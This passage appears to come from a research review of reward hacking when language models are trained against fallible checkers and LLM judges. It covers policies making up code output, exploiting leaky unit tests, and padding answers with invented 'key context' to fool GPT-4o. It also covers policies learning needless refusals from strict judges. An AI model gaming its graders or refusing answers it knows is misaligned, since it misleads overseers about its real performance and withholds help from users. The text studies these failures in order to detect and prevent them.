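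To compare the two, Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in an otherwise exact checker. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. Rejecting right answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the policy learned to avoid the format. Accepting near misses was more harmful. By about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer. GRPO learns only from differences in reward, so improvement stopped.

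In two other runs, the checker accepted any output that contained a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* reports accuracy of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the policy put the word before its ordinary working, but with "python", it earned the reward by writing code, then made up the code's output instead of doing the arithmetic.

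The checker's initial error rate did not predict these results. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the initial false positive rate was very low. They also found that accepting near misses asymmetrically around the right value could cause collapse, while accepting them symmetrically caused only a plateau, despite a higher error rate. For the trigger words, the loss of accuracy depended on how much extra reward the word brought and how often the policy used it before training. The policy did not exploit a word that earned the false reward only half the time.

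### Does training inherit false positives or amplify them?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes a model exploit a checker's errors more, or only preserves a tendency the model already had. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) supports the second view. It compared training on incomplete unit tests with training on repaired ones, and the amount of wrong code that passed the incomplete tests did not grow over 800 steps. Evidence for the first view includes an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, described in *Checking the Checkers*. Six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

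Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result that favours inheritance. If training maximizes the reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Every accepted output gets the same reward, so training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor and leaves the proportion of wrong answers among them unchanged.

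The judge–truth gap can grow under inheritance in this sense. Suppose that for one prompt 20% of a policy's answers are right, 10% are wrong but accepted, and 70% are rejected. Strong training removes the rejected answers and leaves 67% right and 33% wrong. Wrong answers make up a third of accepted answers both before and after training. But the FPR rises from 12.5% to 100% and the gap from 10 points to 33, even though accuracy more than triples. A rising FPR alone is therefore not evidence of amplification.

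Real training differs from this ideal because all prompts share one set of weights. If the checker accepts the wrong answer "97" for one problem, the update makes "97" more likely for other problems too. Updates on problems where the checker rejects "97" make it less likely again. Li and colleagues tested this on 64 multiplication problems with a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. They varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. The checker always accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its FPR over the possible answers stayed constant.

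Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the average share rose to 16%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When every problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference, which is good evidence that shared weights cause the effect.

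Two repairs to a checker can therefore look equally valuable but have different results. Li and colleagues removed either the shared wrong answer or the same number of scattered ones. Removing the shared one raised accuracy by 8 points more than removing the scattered ones at the standard learning rate, and by 38 points more at the higher rate. They suggest that the conflicting studies of language models differ in the same way, because exploiting a gap in one task's unit tests helps only on that task, while overwriting the test file works on every task. They have not tested this on language models, and they planted the errors in their small network instead of letting it discover them.

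Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general condition for amplification, assuming a checker that never rejects a right answer and training in very small steps. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a change of weights most increases the log-probability of right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. Then q grows exactly when

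(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The dot product is positive when learning to prefer right answers to rejected ones also makes the policy prefer accepted wrong answers to right ones. The term with q is never negative and, for fixed directions, increases with q, so hacking can reinforce itself.

Moya and colleagues also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to replace digits in a sequence according to rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. The model had already learned from its fine-tuning examples to copy the hint some of the time. After GRPO, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed the checker, but only 2.2% were correct. The gap of 97.2 points is close to 97.8, the largest possible at this accuracy.

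The training record alone could not have exposed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that if some accepted answers are wrong, the prompts, outputs and verdicts in the record are distributed exactly as they would be if all were right. Any test that uses only the record must therefore report a problem equally often in both cases. The proof does not cover a person who reads the outputs and knows the task, because that person brings separate information about correctness. The researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted the training updates to make the hacks they found less likely. The model's test answers were then correct 95.2% of the time.

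## Training against a judge while a hidden answer key keeps score

The best-known precedent for these experiments, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used human graders. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on reading comprehension and programming with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but correctness, scored with an answer key and unit tests, barely improved. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming.

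Faults in the training code may account for much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, corrected them for one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In that experiment, the policy was originally trained on only the opening of each passage and its reward model was given none of the passage, so in most cases neither had enough information to identify the right answer. An answer key can show that accuracy stayed flat, but not whether the grader misdirected the training or the policy had no way to improve. Distinguishing these explanations requires a control run that rewards correct answers, which both of the main experiments with LLM judges include.

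### A model that grades its own arithmetic

Zhou used Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, as both policy and judge. The questions came from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school math word problems. In each round of training, the model answered 128 questions four times each and scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer. Answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as accepted. Zhou then used DPO to train the policy on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same question. After two rounds, Zhou used a hidden answer key to check the policy's answers to 1,319 new questions.

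The policy had to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. This deliberate restriction kept accuracy near 20%, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing.

On average over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of right answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. By the end, the judge accepted more than four times as many answers as were right.

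Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made it a more lenient judge instead of a more convincing writer. Zhou ruled this out by having an untrained copy grade the answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, the copy's FPR rose from 65% to 89%. In the same test, it rose from 44% to 93% with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% with a 14-billion-parameter model. The number of wrong answers hardly changed. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training, so a preference for longer answers cannot explain the result.

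The control replaced the judge's verdicts with exact answers and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the judge–truth gap moved by less than 1. In the matching run with the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat, so the inflated score comes from the judge's reward and not from DPO itself. But the policy learned little even from perfect rewards. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that acceptance can rise without accuracy, but much weaker evidence that the judge's reward kept the policy from learning more.

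### What another judge would have reported

Many studies have no answer key and rely on a second judge to confirm an improvement. Zhou's error rates make it possible to calculate what such a judge would have reported here. Four other judges graded the same policy's answers, and the paper gives each judge's FPR and the difference TPR − FPR. With a for the policy's accuracy, the formula for acceptance becomes

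acceptance = FPR + a × (TPR − FPR)

For Gemma-3-12B this gives 0.764 + 0.209 × 0.207 = 0.81 before training and 0.918 + 0.202 × 0.051 = 0.93 after. The figures in the table's last column are calculated this way and do not appear in the paper.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All answers accepted, before → after (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% → 90.6% | 71.6% → 91.8% |
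| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 66.0% → 85.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 64.8% → 79.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 80.7% → 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 53.6% → 58.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, unanimous | 43.8% → 55.2% | 50.3% → 56.9% |

For the training judge, the calculation gives 71.6% at the start, which matches Zhou's measurement. It gives 91.8% at the end, lower than the reported average of 93.8%, because the error rates come from the single run with the least inflation.

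The score based on the answer key went from 20.9% to 20.2%, but it would have risen under every one of these graders. Under the 14-billion-parameter judge, the rise would have been 15 points. Llama's 5-point rise is the smallest, but chance alone would seldom produce a rise that large on 1,319 questions. After training, Llama accepted a larger share of the wrong answers and a smaller share of the correct ones (its TPR fell from 75% to 65%), so it became worse at grading both kinds of answer even though the overall score it gave went up.

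A researcher who used Gemma or Llama as the gold reward would have noticed that the gold score rose less than the proxy and might have suspected some hacking, but would still have concluded that the policy had improved. Liu and colleagues found the same problem with policies that surrounded their answers with deceptive text. Here the problem arises from ordinary wrong answers to school arithmetic, which contain nothing a reader would recognize as an attack on the judge.

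Using several judges as the training reward made a held-out judge even less reliable. Zhou trained the policy to satisfy the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges at once, with Qwen3-14B as the held-out judge. The panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73% and the held-out judge's rose from 56% to 85%, while accuracy did not change. Errors shared by the judges would have this effect.

### Small gaps with unreliable judges

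The gap was much smaller when the policy could use chain-of-thought reasoning. With it, Qwen3-4B started at 84% accuracy on a variant of the grade-school problems, and the gap after training was 9 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 89% of its answers were truthful at the start, and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were true.

The bound predicts a small gap when accuracy is this high, so a small gap does not show that the judge had become trustworthy. In the chain-of-thought run, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training.

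Large gaps also occur without suppressed reasoning. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode on, write programs for 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that is regularly extended with recent ones. Hidden unit tests served as the gold reward. The programs passed 30% of the time, but when the model judged its own programs, it accepted 45% of those that failed, which produced a gap of 27.5 points. Zhou took this measurement before any training, so it shows that the judge was unreliable on an ordinary task, but not what optimization would have added to the gap.

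The policy doesn't always learn to exploit the judge's errors, however. Gemma-3-12B was trained as both policy and judge in five runs that differed only in their random seed. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two, so a study with one run per model could have reached either conclusion about Gemma. Accuracy stayed near 24% throughout. In the three runs where acceptance rose, the outputs grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. The Qwen policy's accepted errors, by contrast, had become shorter. With Llama-3.1-8B in both roles the effect was weaker, and that judge accepted only 13% of wrong answers at the start.

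Zhou proposes having the judge commit to its own answer first, which gave an FPR of 1.2%. Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only a match. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy again stayed essentially flat, so the stricter judge removed the false appearance of progress but did not improve the policy.

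### Twelve policy–judge pairs under GRPO

Zhou's main results come from a policy that graded itself, used a format that kept it from showing ordinary working, and was trained with DPO. Wang instead used separate judge models that did not change during training, had the policies write out full solutions, and trained them with GRPO. The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked solutions to GSM8K problems. At the start, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems.

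Eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, supplied the reward in twelve pairings. Each judge was shown a problem and a solution and asked whether the final answer was correct, yes or no. The reward depended on how much more probable "yes" was than "no".

The table gives the results for the smaller policy after 150 steps. Accuracy is measured on *greedy* answers, where the policy always picks the most probable next token.

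| Source of the reward | Answers accepted by that judge, start → step 150 | Answers right, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
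| Exact answers (control) | – | 33% → 32% |

Acceptance rose in all eleven pairs for which Wang recorded it. The largest gain in any pair's average accuracy at any time during training was 3.7 percentage points. That is about one standard error on 200 problems, and it is the best of more than twenty measurements in that pair, so a policy that had learned nothing could easily have produced it. Small real gains remain possible, since single runs gained as much as 8.5 points and Wang did not run a test that could exclude a modest improvement.

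With exact answers as the reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points on 500 test problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the same recipe could improve this policy. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), which is compatible with no gain. Its flat accuracy under the Qwen2.5-7B judge is therefore not evidence against that judge, because correct rewards did no better within 150 steps. The control is evidence against the weaker judges, since the smaller policy's accuracy was 32% after training on exact answers, while five of the seven judges lowered it to 25% or less.

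For the larger policy, too, the contrast depends on the judge. With the weakest judges, accuracy fell from 61% to between 43% and 47%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, it was 61% after 150 steps, compared with 65% in the control, and on 200 problems a 4-point gap could be chance. Wang detected a gain with exact answers and none with the judges, but that does not by itself establish a difference between the two.

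Wang mainly asked what determines how far a judge can be fooled. AUC measures a judge's skill as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC before training were fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the eventual rise in FPR. The interval around that figure (−0.94 to −0.14) is too narrow because the twelve pairs share judges and policies. The larger judge in each family was also fooled less, but size was a poor predictor across families. With the smaller policy, the judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters came to accept 37% (Qwen), 67% (Llama) and 85% (OLMo) of the wrong answers that they would at first have rejected.

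In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a judge's agreement with a gold judge before training did not predict how training would end. Here, a judge's AUC against exact answers predicted the outcome moderately well. The tasks and judges differ too much for a direct comparison, but an answer key may be useful for choosing a judge as well as for checking the result.

An LLM agent sorted 220 accepted wrong answers by their first error. It attributed 127 to a wrong plan (such as a missing step or the wrong operation), 54 to faulty arithmetic and 28 to a misread quantity. In most pairs, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that did not. The policies had not found any stylistic trick, and the documented judge biases about length and tone would have been little help in predicting these failures.

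The answer key also needed care, because a strict rule for recognizing answers could show a collapse in accuracy that had not occurred. Wang originally counted an answer as right only if it followed a prescribed marker. Some policies stopped writing the marker during training, so the program marked their correct answers wrong. In two runs of the smaller policy with the Qwen2.5-7B judge, final accuracy was 1% and 6% under this rule, but measured accuracy did not fall under a rule that also accepted the last number in the solution.

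Wang found 17 mistakes in the more lenient rule. Twelve of them were among 50 disagreements with the Qwen2.5-7B judge over the larger policy's answers. In one, the program took the "2" in "240 oysters in 2 hours" as the final answer. When a poor judge disagrees with an answer key, the judge is usually wrong, but as judges improve, the key's errors account for a larger share of the disagreements.

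### Why sampled accuracy rises and then falls

The training logs appear to contradict the greedy results. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the accuracy of the policy's solutions during training rose and later fell. With the smaller policy and the Qwen2.5-3B judge, accuracy rose from 24% to a peak of 39% around step 40. This rise and fall resembles the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

Training, however, uses sampled solutions. The policy draws each token at random according to its probability, and an unlucky draw at any step can spoil a solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the policy gives the right continuation a probability of 90% at each one. Greedy decoding then solves the problem every time, while sampling solves it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If training raises the probability at each step to 97%, sampled accuracy rises to 74% and greedy accuracy stays at 100%.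 The policy makes fewer random slips, but it can't solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

Wang calls this *sampling sharpening* and tested for it by comparing the policy before training and after 50 steps on the 200 test problems. Under the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the smaller policy's sampled accuracy rose by 13 percentage points and its greedy accuracy by 0.4. The larger policy's sampled accuracy rose by 23 points and its greedy accuracy by 3.5, though the greedy gain could be chance. Most of the improvement was on problems that greedy decoding already solved, where the smaller policy's sampled accuracy went from 33% to 67%.

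Any reward that ranks a policy's usual solution above its random mistakes can cause sharpening. A fallible judge often ranks them this way, and so does an answer key. In the control runs, rewards based on exact answers also produced sharpening by step 50, with no detectable gain in greedy accuracy until later.

Once the samples are concentrated on the greedy answer, sampled accuracy can't rise much further without new skill, and it falls if the greedy answers get worse. The pair with the smallest judge, Qwen3-0.6B, shows this sequence. On 100 test problems, the larger policy's sampled accuracy rose from 37% to about 50% between steps 35 and 90. Its greedy accuracy on the same problems was 61% at the start, 64% at step 30 and 47.5% at step 150.

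Sampled accuracy can therefore rise through sharpening and later fall as the policy exploits the judge, without the judge ever teaching the policy to solve new problems. The hacking usually began before the peak. In 33 of 42 runs, the judge's FPR had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% before sampled accuracy entered its best ten-step stretch. Stopping at the peak in those runs would have preserved the sharper samples, but the policy would already have been exploiting the judge.

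Whether sharpening counts as improvement depends on how people use the model. If they receive sampled answers, they benefit from fewer slips, and a score can reasonably include that benefit. To test whether training against a judge made the policy better at mathematics, it is better to measure greedy accuracy on held-out problems, or sampled accuracy at several temperatures.

The evidence for sharpening has gaps. Wang checked four of the pairs whose sampled accuracy rose, all at step 50, although sampled accuracy in one pair peaked near step 130. Sharpening also doesn't explain all of the gain, since the larger policy's sampled accuracy rose from 12% to 22% on problems that greedy decoding got wrong. One of the planned validity checks failed because the starting policies' greedy accuracy was 2 to 3 points below the figures from the training runs. Wang did not find the reason, but the classification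 is the same with either set of figures.

### Judges that can see the correct answer

Some judges accept outputs that contain no answer, such as a stock phrase or a stray symbol, even when they have the correct answer for reference. Having the correct answer should still make a judge harder to fool with a plausible wrong solution.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of these patterns a policy would exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each of seven judges, from 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, served in turn as the only source of reward. A rule-based checker graded the same outputs, but its grades were not used in training. People audited 200 of the checker's verdicts and agreed with 195; the other five were on correct answers in the wrong format.

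Their prediction rests on a quantity they call *exposure*:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of outputs in a training step, here 256. The propensity p is the share of the starting policy's outputs that follow the pattern, and the FPR is the rate at which the judge accepts that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training.

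A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test outputs that followed it, were wrong, and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two measurements in a row. In the main experiment, the policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of 36 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest FPR in 6, and the highest propensity in 2.

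In six further runs, the pattern the judge accepted more often was the one the policy produced less often. In one run, the judge accepted pattern A 61% of the time and pattern B 90% of the time, but the policy produced A in 2.1% of its outputs and B in 0.6%, so the exposures were about 3.3 and 1.4 rewards per step. An audit of the judge alone would have rated B the greater risk, but the policy exploited A. In all six runs, the policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

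Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began after about 280 steps divided by the exposure, because a pattern needed several hundred rewards to take hold. For pattern A, this formula gives step 82, but the policy reached the threshold at step 60. The formula covers only the first exploit. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often appeared later, and in some it displaced the first.

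A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it in training. Lyu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier with the base model it was fine-tuned from. On a balanced set of the policy's own answers, the verifier was right 98% of the time and the base model 93%. On hard problems, policies exploited the verifier in all three runs and the base model in one. Huang and colleagues had earlier reported a similar contrast. Fine-tuning had made the verifier more accurate on real answers but also more likely to accept empty ones. The safest judge in training, xVerify-0.5B-I, was also the smallest.

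All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues had divided the problems by how often the untrained policy solved them, and no pattern took hold on the easy ones, even with exposures as high as 9.4. Part of the reason lies in how GRPO calculates the advantage. If a judge accepts a share q of the eight outputs in a group, each accepted output gets an advantage of

√[7(1 − q) / 8q]

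Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of outputs on hard problems and 65% on easy ones, which gives an accepted output an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. An empty answer that the judge accepts on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, the judge also accepts several correct solutions, so training reinforces the empty answer less. But the two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

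The same formula explains why one prediction failed. In four extra runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's outputs overall. The pattern earned many rewards in total but hardly more per output than average, so GRPO reinforced it only weakly.

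Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the fine-tuning data because the untrained policy almost never produced them (19 cases in about 175,000 outputs). The planted patterns appeared in about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six runs with conflicting factors. In three control runs without planted patterns, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps, even with the most vulnerable judge. The results are good evidence about which known weakness a policy will exploit once it has started to produce the relevant pattern. They do not show how often a policy would find such a weakness by itself, and a larger policy might find patterns that nobody had listed.

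### An unplanned case with GPT-4o as the judge

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case without planted patterns, an anomaly in a project about something else. The project used GRPO to train each of four models on four mixtures of rewards. One reward came from GPT-4o, which compared answers to general-knowledge questions with the correct answers. Nothing unusual happened in 15 of the 16 runs. In the other, Qwen3-4B's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had not trained on, stayed near 5% for 400 steps and then climbed to about 95%.

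On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of this policy's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its significant words. For the untrained model, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. Word matching is a rough check, because a wrong answer can mention the right name and a right answer can use different words. Neither error seems likely to explain a difference of almost 25 points that appeared in only one run. The post does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% in the training record.

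Rerunning the judge would not have exposed the problem, because five passes over the same answers gave scores between 32% and 34%. The policy had learned to write long answers with headings, bullet points and invented sections of "key context". This hack relied on style, unlike the plain wrong solutions in Wang's runs, and it worked even though the judge was given the correct answer.

To test the effect of style, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat the answers of the models that had not hacked, without changing their content. Their SimpleQA scores rose by 11 to 12 percentage points, and by 15 to 17 points when a stronger model did the reformatting. Format may well have caused the gains, but the rewriting models could also have added correct facts, and a stronger model would do so more often. Su does not report how many of the rewritten answers contained the reference answer, which would have settled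 the question.

Su later replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and has seen no further hacking in many more runs. The more runs there were, the more reassuring this is. If each run still had a 1 in 16 chance of hacking, there would be a 36% chance of seeing none in 16 new runs.

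## Factual questions: a loss that average accuracy does not show

Judges in the arithmetic experiments did damage by accepting wrong answers, but a judge can also do damage by rejecting right ones if the policy can decline to answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, report 814 training runs in which policies learned to answer short factual questions from memory or to say "I don't know". Some policies stopped answering almost all the questions in a category, even though they could answer them correctly. Their accuracy and abstention rates did not show this loss.

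### Rewarding "I don't know"

Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO for 120 steps. Each run used 750 training questions from one of three public collections (PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-open) and about 750 others for testing. An answer received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always received 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

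Doubling these rewards and subtracting 1 gives 1, −1 and 0. *TruthRL* (2025) uses this three-level reward to make abstaining better than a wrong answer. The original and rescaled rewards produce the same advantages in GRPO.

The graders included an answer key, five reference-free judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger reference-free judge. The smaller judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained with it learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. At the "key-matched" setting, a judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and at the strictest setting it accepted about 35%.

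If a share ρ of the answers is right, any judge that accepts a smaller share A of all answers must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. On PopQA, 83% of Llama's answers were right and the strictest Qwen judge accepted 37%, so it had to reject at least 55% of the right answers, and its own tendencies determined which ones.

String matching misses valid answers, so an answer's truth label was "right" if it matched the key or if Sonnet, shown the reference answer, judged it correct. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet on 93% of the 189 answers they could settle. They confirmed 85% of the refused answers that Sonnet had called right.

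### Verdicts on single answers

The policies learned little about which individual answers were right. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorized it for that question. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. In the arithmetic experiments, policies gave more convincing wrong answers to new problems too. This may be because a faulty method can be applied to any problem, while a false fact about one film does not help with questions about another.

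The 3-point figure compares the judges with one another, so it leaves out errors they share. By that measure, 9% of the effect on training questions carried over, compared with 26% when measured against graders with random errors.

Correct verdicts carried over little better. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained model under a simple rule. The untrained model sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained on the questions where the samples agreed least. It abstained exactly as often as the trained policy. Matching the abstention rates is necessary because, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out, a model can look very accurate by answering only the few questions it is most confident about.

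On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Sonnet's policies scored 0.3 points above it, which could be chance. By the paper's estimate, a grader that knows the answers corrects about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

That estimate depends on the training recipe, which used a fairly strong KL penalty (weight 0.2). In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used a weight of 0.001, up to 10,000 training questions and no reward for abstaining. Accuracy on unseen facts rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms across three models. They attribute most of the gain to easier recall of facts the models had already stored, so the two papers differ more on how much training can improve access to stored knowledge than on whether it adds new knowledge.

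### How a policy lost a category

Seventeen of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the strictest Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. The judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% chance of being correct, below its 98% threshold.

To test the effect on new questions, Yue and Vance listed 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, with the accepted capitals for each. Before training, Llama correctly gave the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training with this judge, it refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously answered correctly and 1% of the present-day ones. For example, it still answered for Kazakhstan, but not for Yugoslavia or South Vietnam.

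GRPO amplifies the harm from such rejections. Suppose the policy answers "Rome" in seven of eight samples and says "I don't know" in the other. If the judge rejects "Rome", the refusal gets a reward of 0.5 and the answers get 0. The refusal then has an advantage of √7, or about +2.6, and each answer has about −0.4. These advantages would be the same if the refusal's reward were only 0.1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *KARL* (2026) describes this effect in groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, and links it to an early collapse into abstaining.

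In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, when the checker rejected right answers in one format, the policy learned to use another. Here, the policy couldn't change what a question was about, so it could avoid rejection only by not answering. Because the policy uses the same weights for all questions, the habit of not answering spread to similar questions.

The policies also exaggerated the judges' pattern. At the strictest setting, the OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones. Llama policies trained with this judge separated the two groups almost completely, refusing 89% of the former-state capitals and 5% of the present-day ones.

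General strictness explains part of the loss. Yue and Vance trained other policies on the answer key with random rejections added, so that these policies abstained as often as those trained with the judges. With Llama, they refused 50% of the questions about former-state capitals, compared with 89% to 98% for policies trained with the four main judges. With Qwen, they refused 19%, compared with 53% to 82%.

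### Changing twelve verdicts

To test causation, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from the Qwen judge's rejections at the key-matched setting. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers and trained three Llama policies on each version of the list.

With all twelve answers accepted, the policies refused 5% of the former-state capitals on the new list (0%, 1% and 13% in the three runs). With all twelve rejected, they refused 90% (79%, 93% and 100%). Refusals of present-day capitals stayed at or below 2%. This is strong evidence that, at a strictness a developer might reasonably choose, the twelve verdicts caused the loss.

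With a stricter list, copied from the Mistral judge, rejecting only a few answers was enough to raise the refusal rate. Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals when the list rejected none of the twelve answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve. For Qwen the figures were 15%, 41% and 76%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the two runs for Llama's 31% differed widely, at 9% and 54%.

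The policies still knew most of the capitals they had declined to give. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" during decoding, policies trained with the four judges at the strictest setting gave the right capital for 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the former states they had previously declined to answer about. An ordinary accuracy score cannot distinguish such a refusal from ignorance.

### More judges, or none

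A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss. When the panel was set to accept 35% of answers, it rejected eleven of the twelve former-state answers from Qwen and ten of those from Llama. The resulting Qwen and Llama policies refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The panel distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but the members' errors were correlated. When one of the four main judges rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

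A more lenient panel might do better. Set to accept as many wrong answers as single judges did at a 50% acceptance rate, it would have rejected only two and four of the twelve. Yue and Vance did not train policies with that panel.

They had more success without an outside grader. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy and, if at least 20 agreed, treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Averaged over both policies and all three collections, this method matched training with the answer key to within 0.2 points. Qwen refused 9% of the questions about former-state capitals, and Llama refused 11%.

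The method fails when a policy is confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, when 20 to 25 of Qwen's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 47% of the time, and the trained policy scored 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key. A stricter cutoff fixed this, but choosing it requires some labelled answers.

### What the averages recorded

The table gives Llama's results on PopQA. "True reward" is the training reward recalculated from the truth labels and put on a scale of 0 to 100, where a policy that always abstains scores 50.

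| Source of the reward | True reward | Questions refused | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 10% | 2% |
| Sonnet | 84.2 | 7% | 0% |
| Policy's own vote | 82.9 | 19% | 11% |
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 81.7 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, key-matched | 81.0 | 26% | 42% |
| Qwen judge, strictest | 69.0 | 61% | 98% |

Policies trained with the key-matched judge refused to give 42% of the former-state capitals they knew, with single runs ranging from 10% to 68%. The judge otherwise looks like a reasonable choice, because its policies earned slightly more than the untrained model and gave 6 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 18 at the lenient threshold.

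At the strictest setting, the averages do show a loss, but not which categories it falls in. Across all three collections, policies trained with judges refused to give 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same abstention rate. Training with judges shifted the refusals into particular categories without increasing the total.

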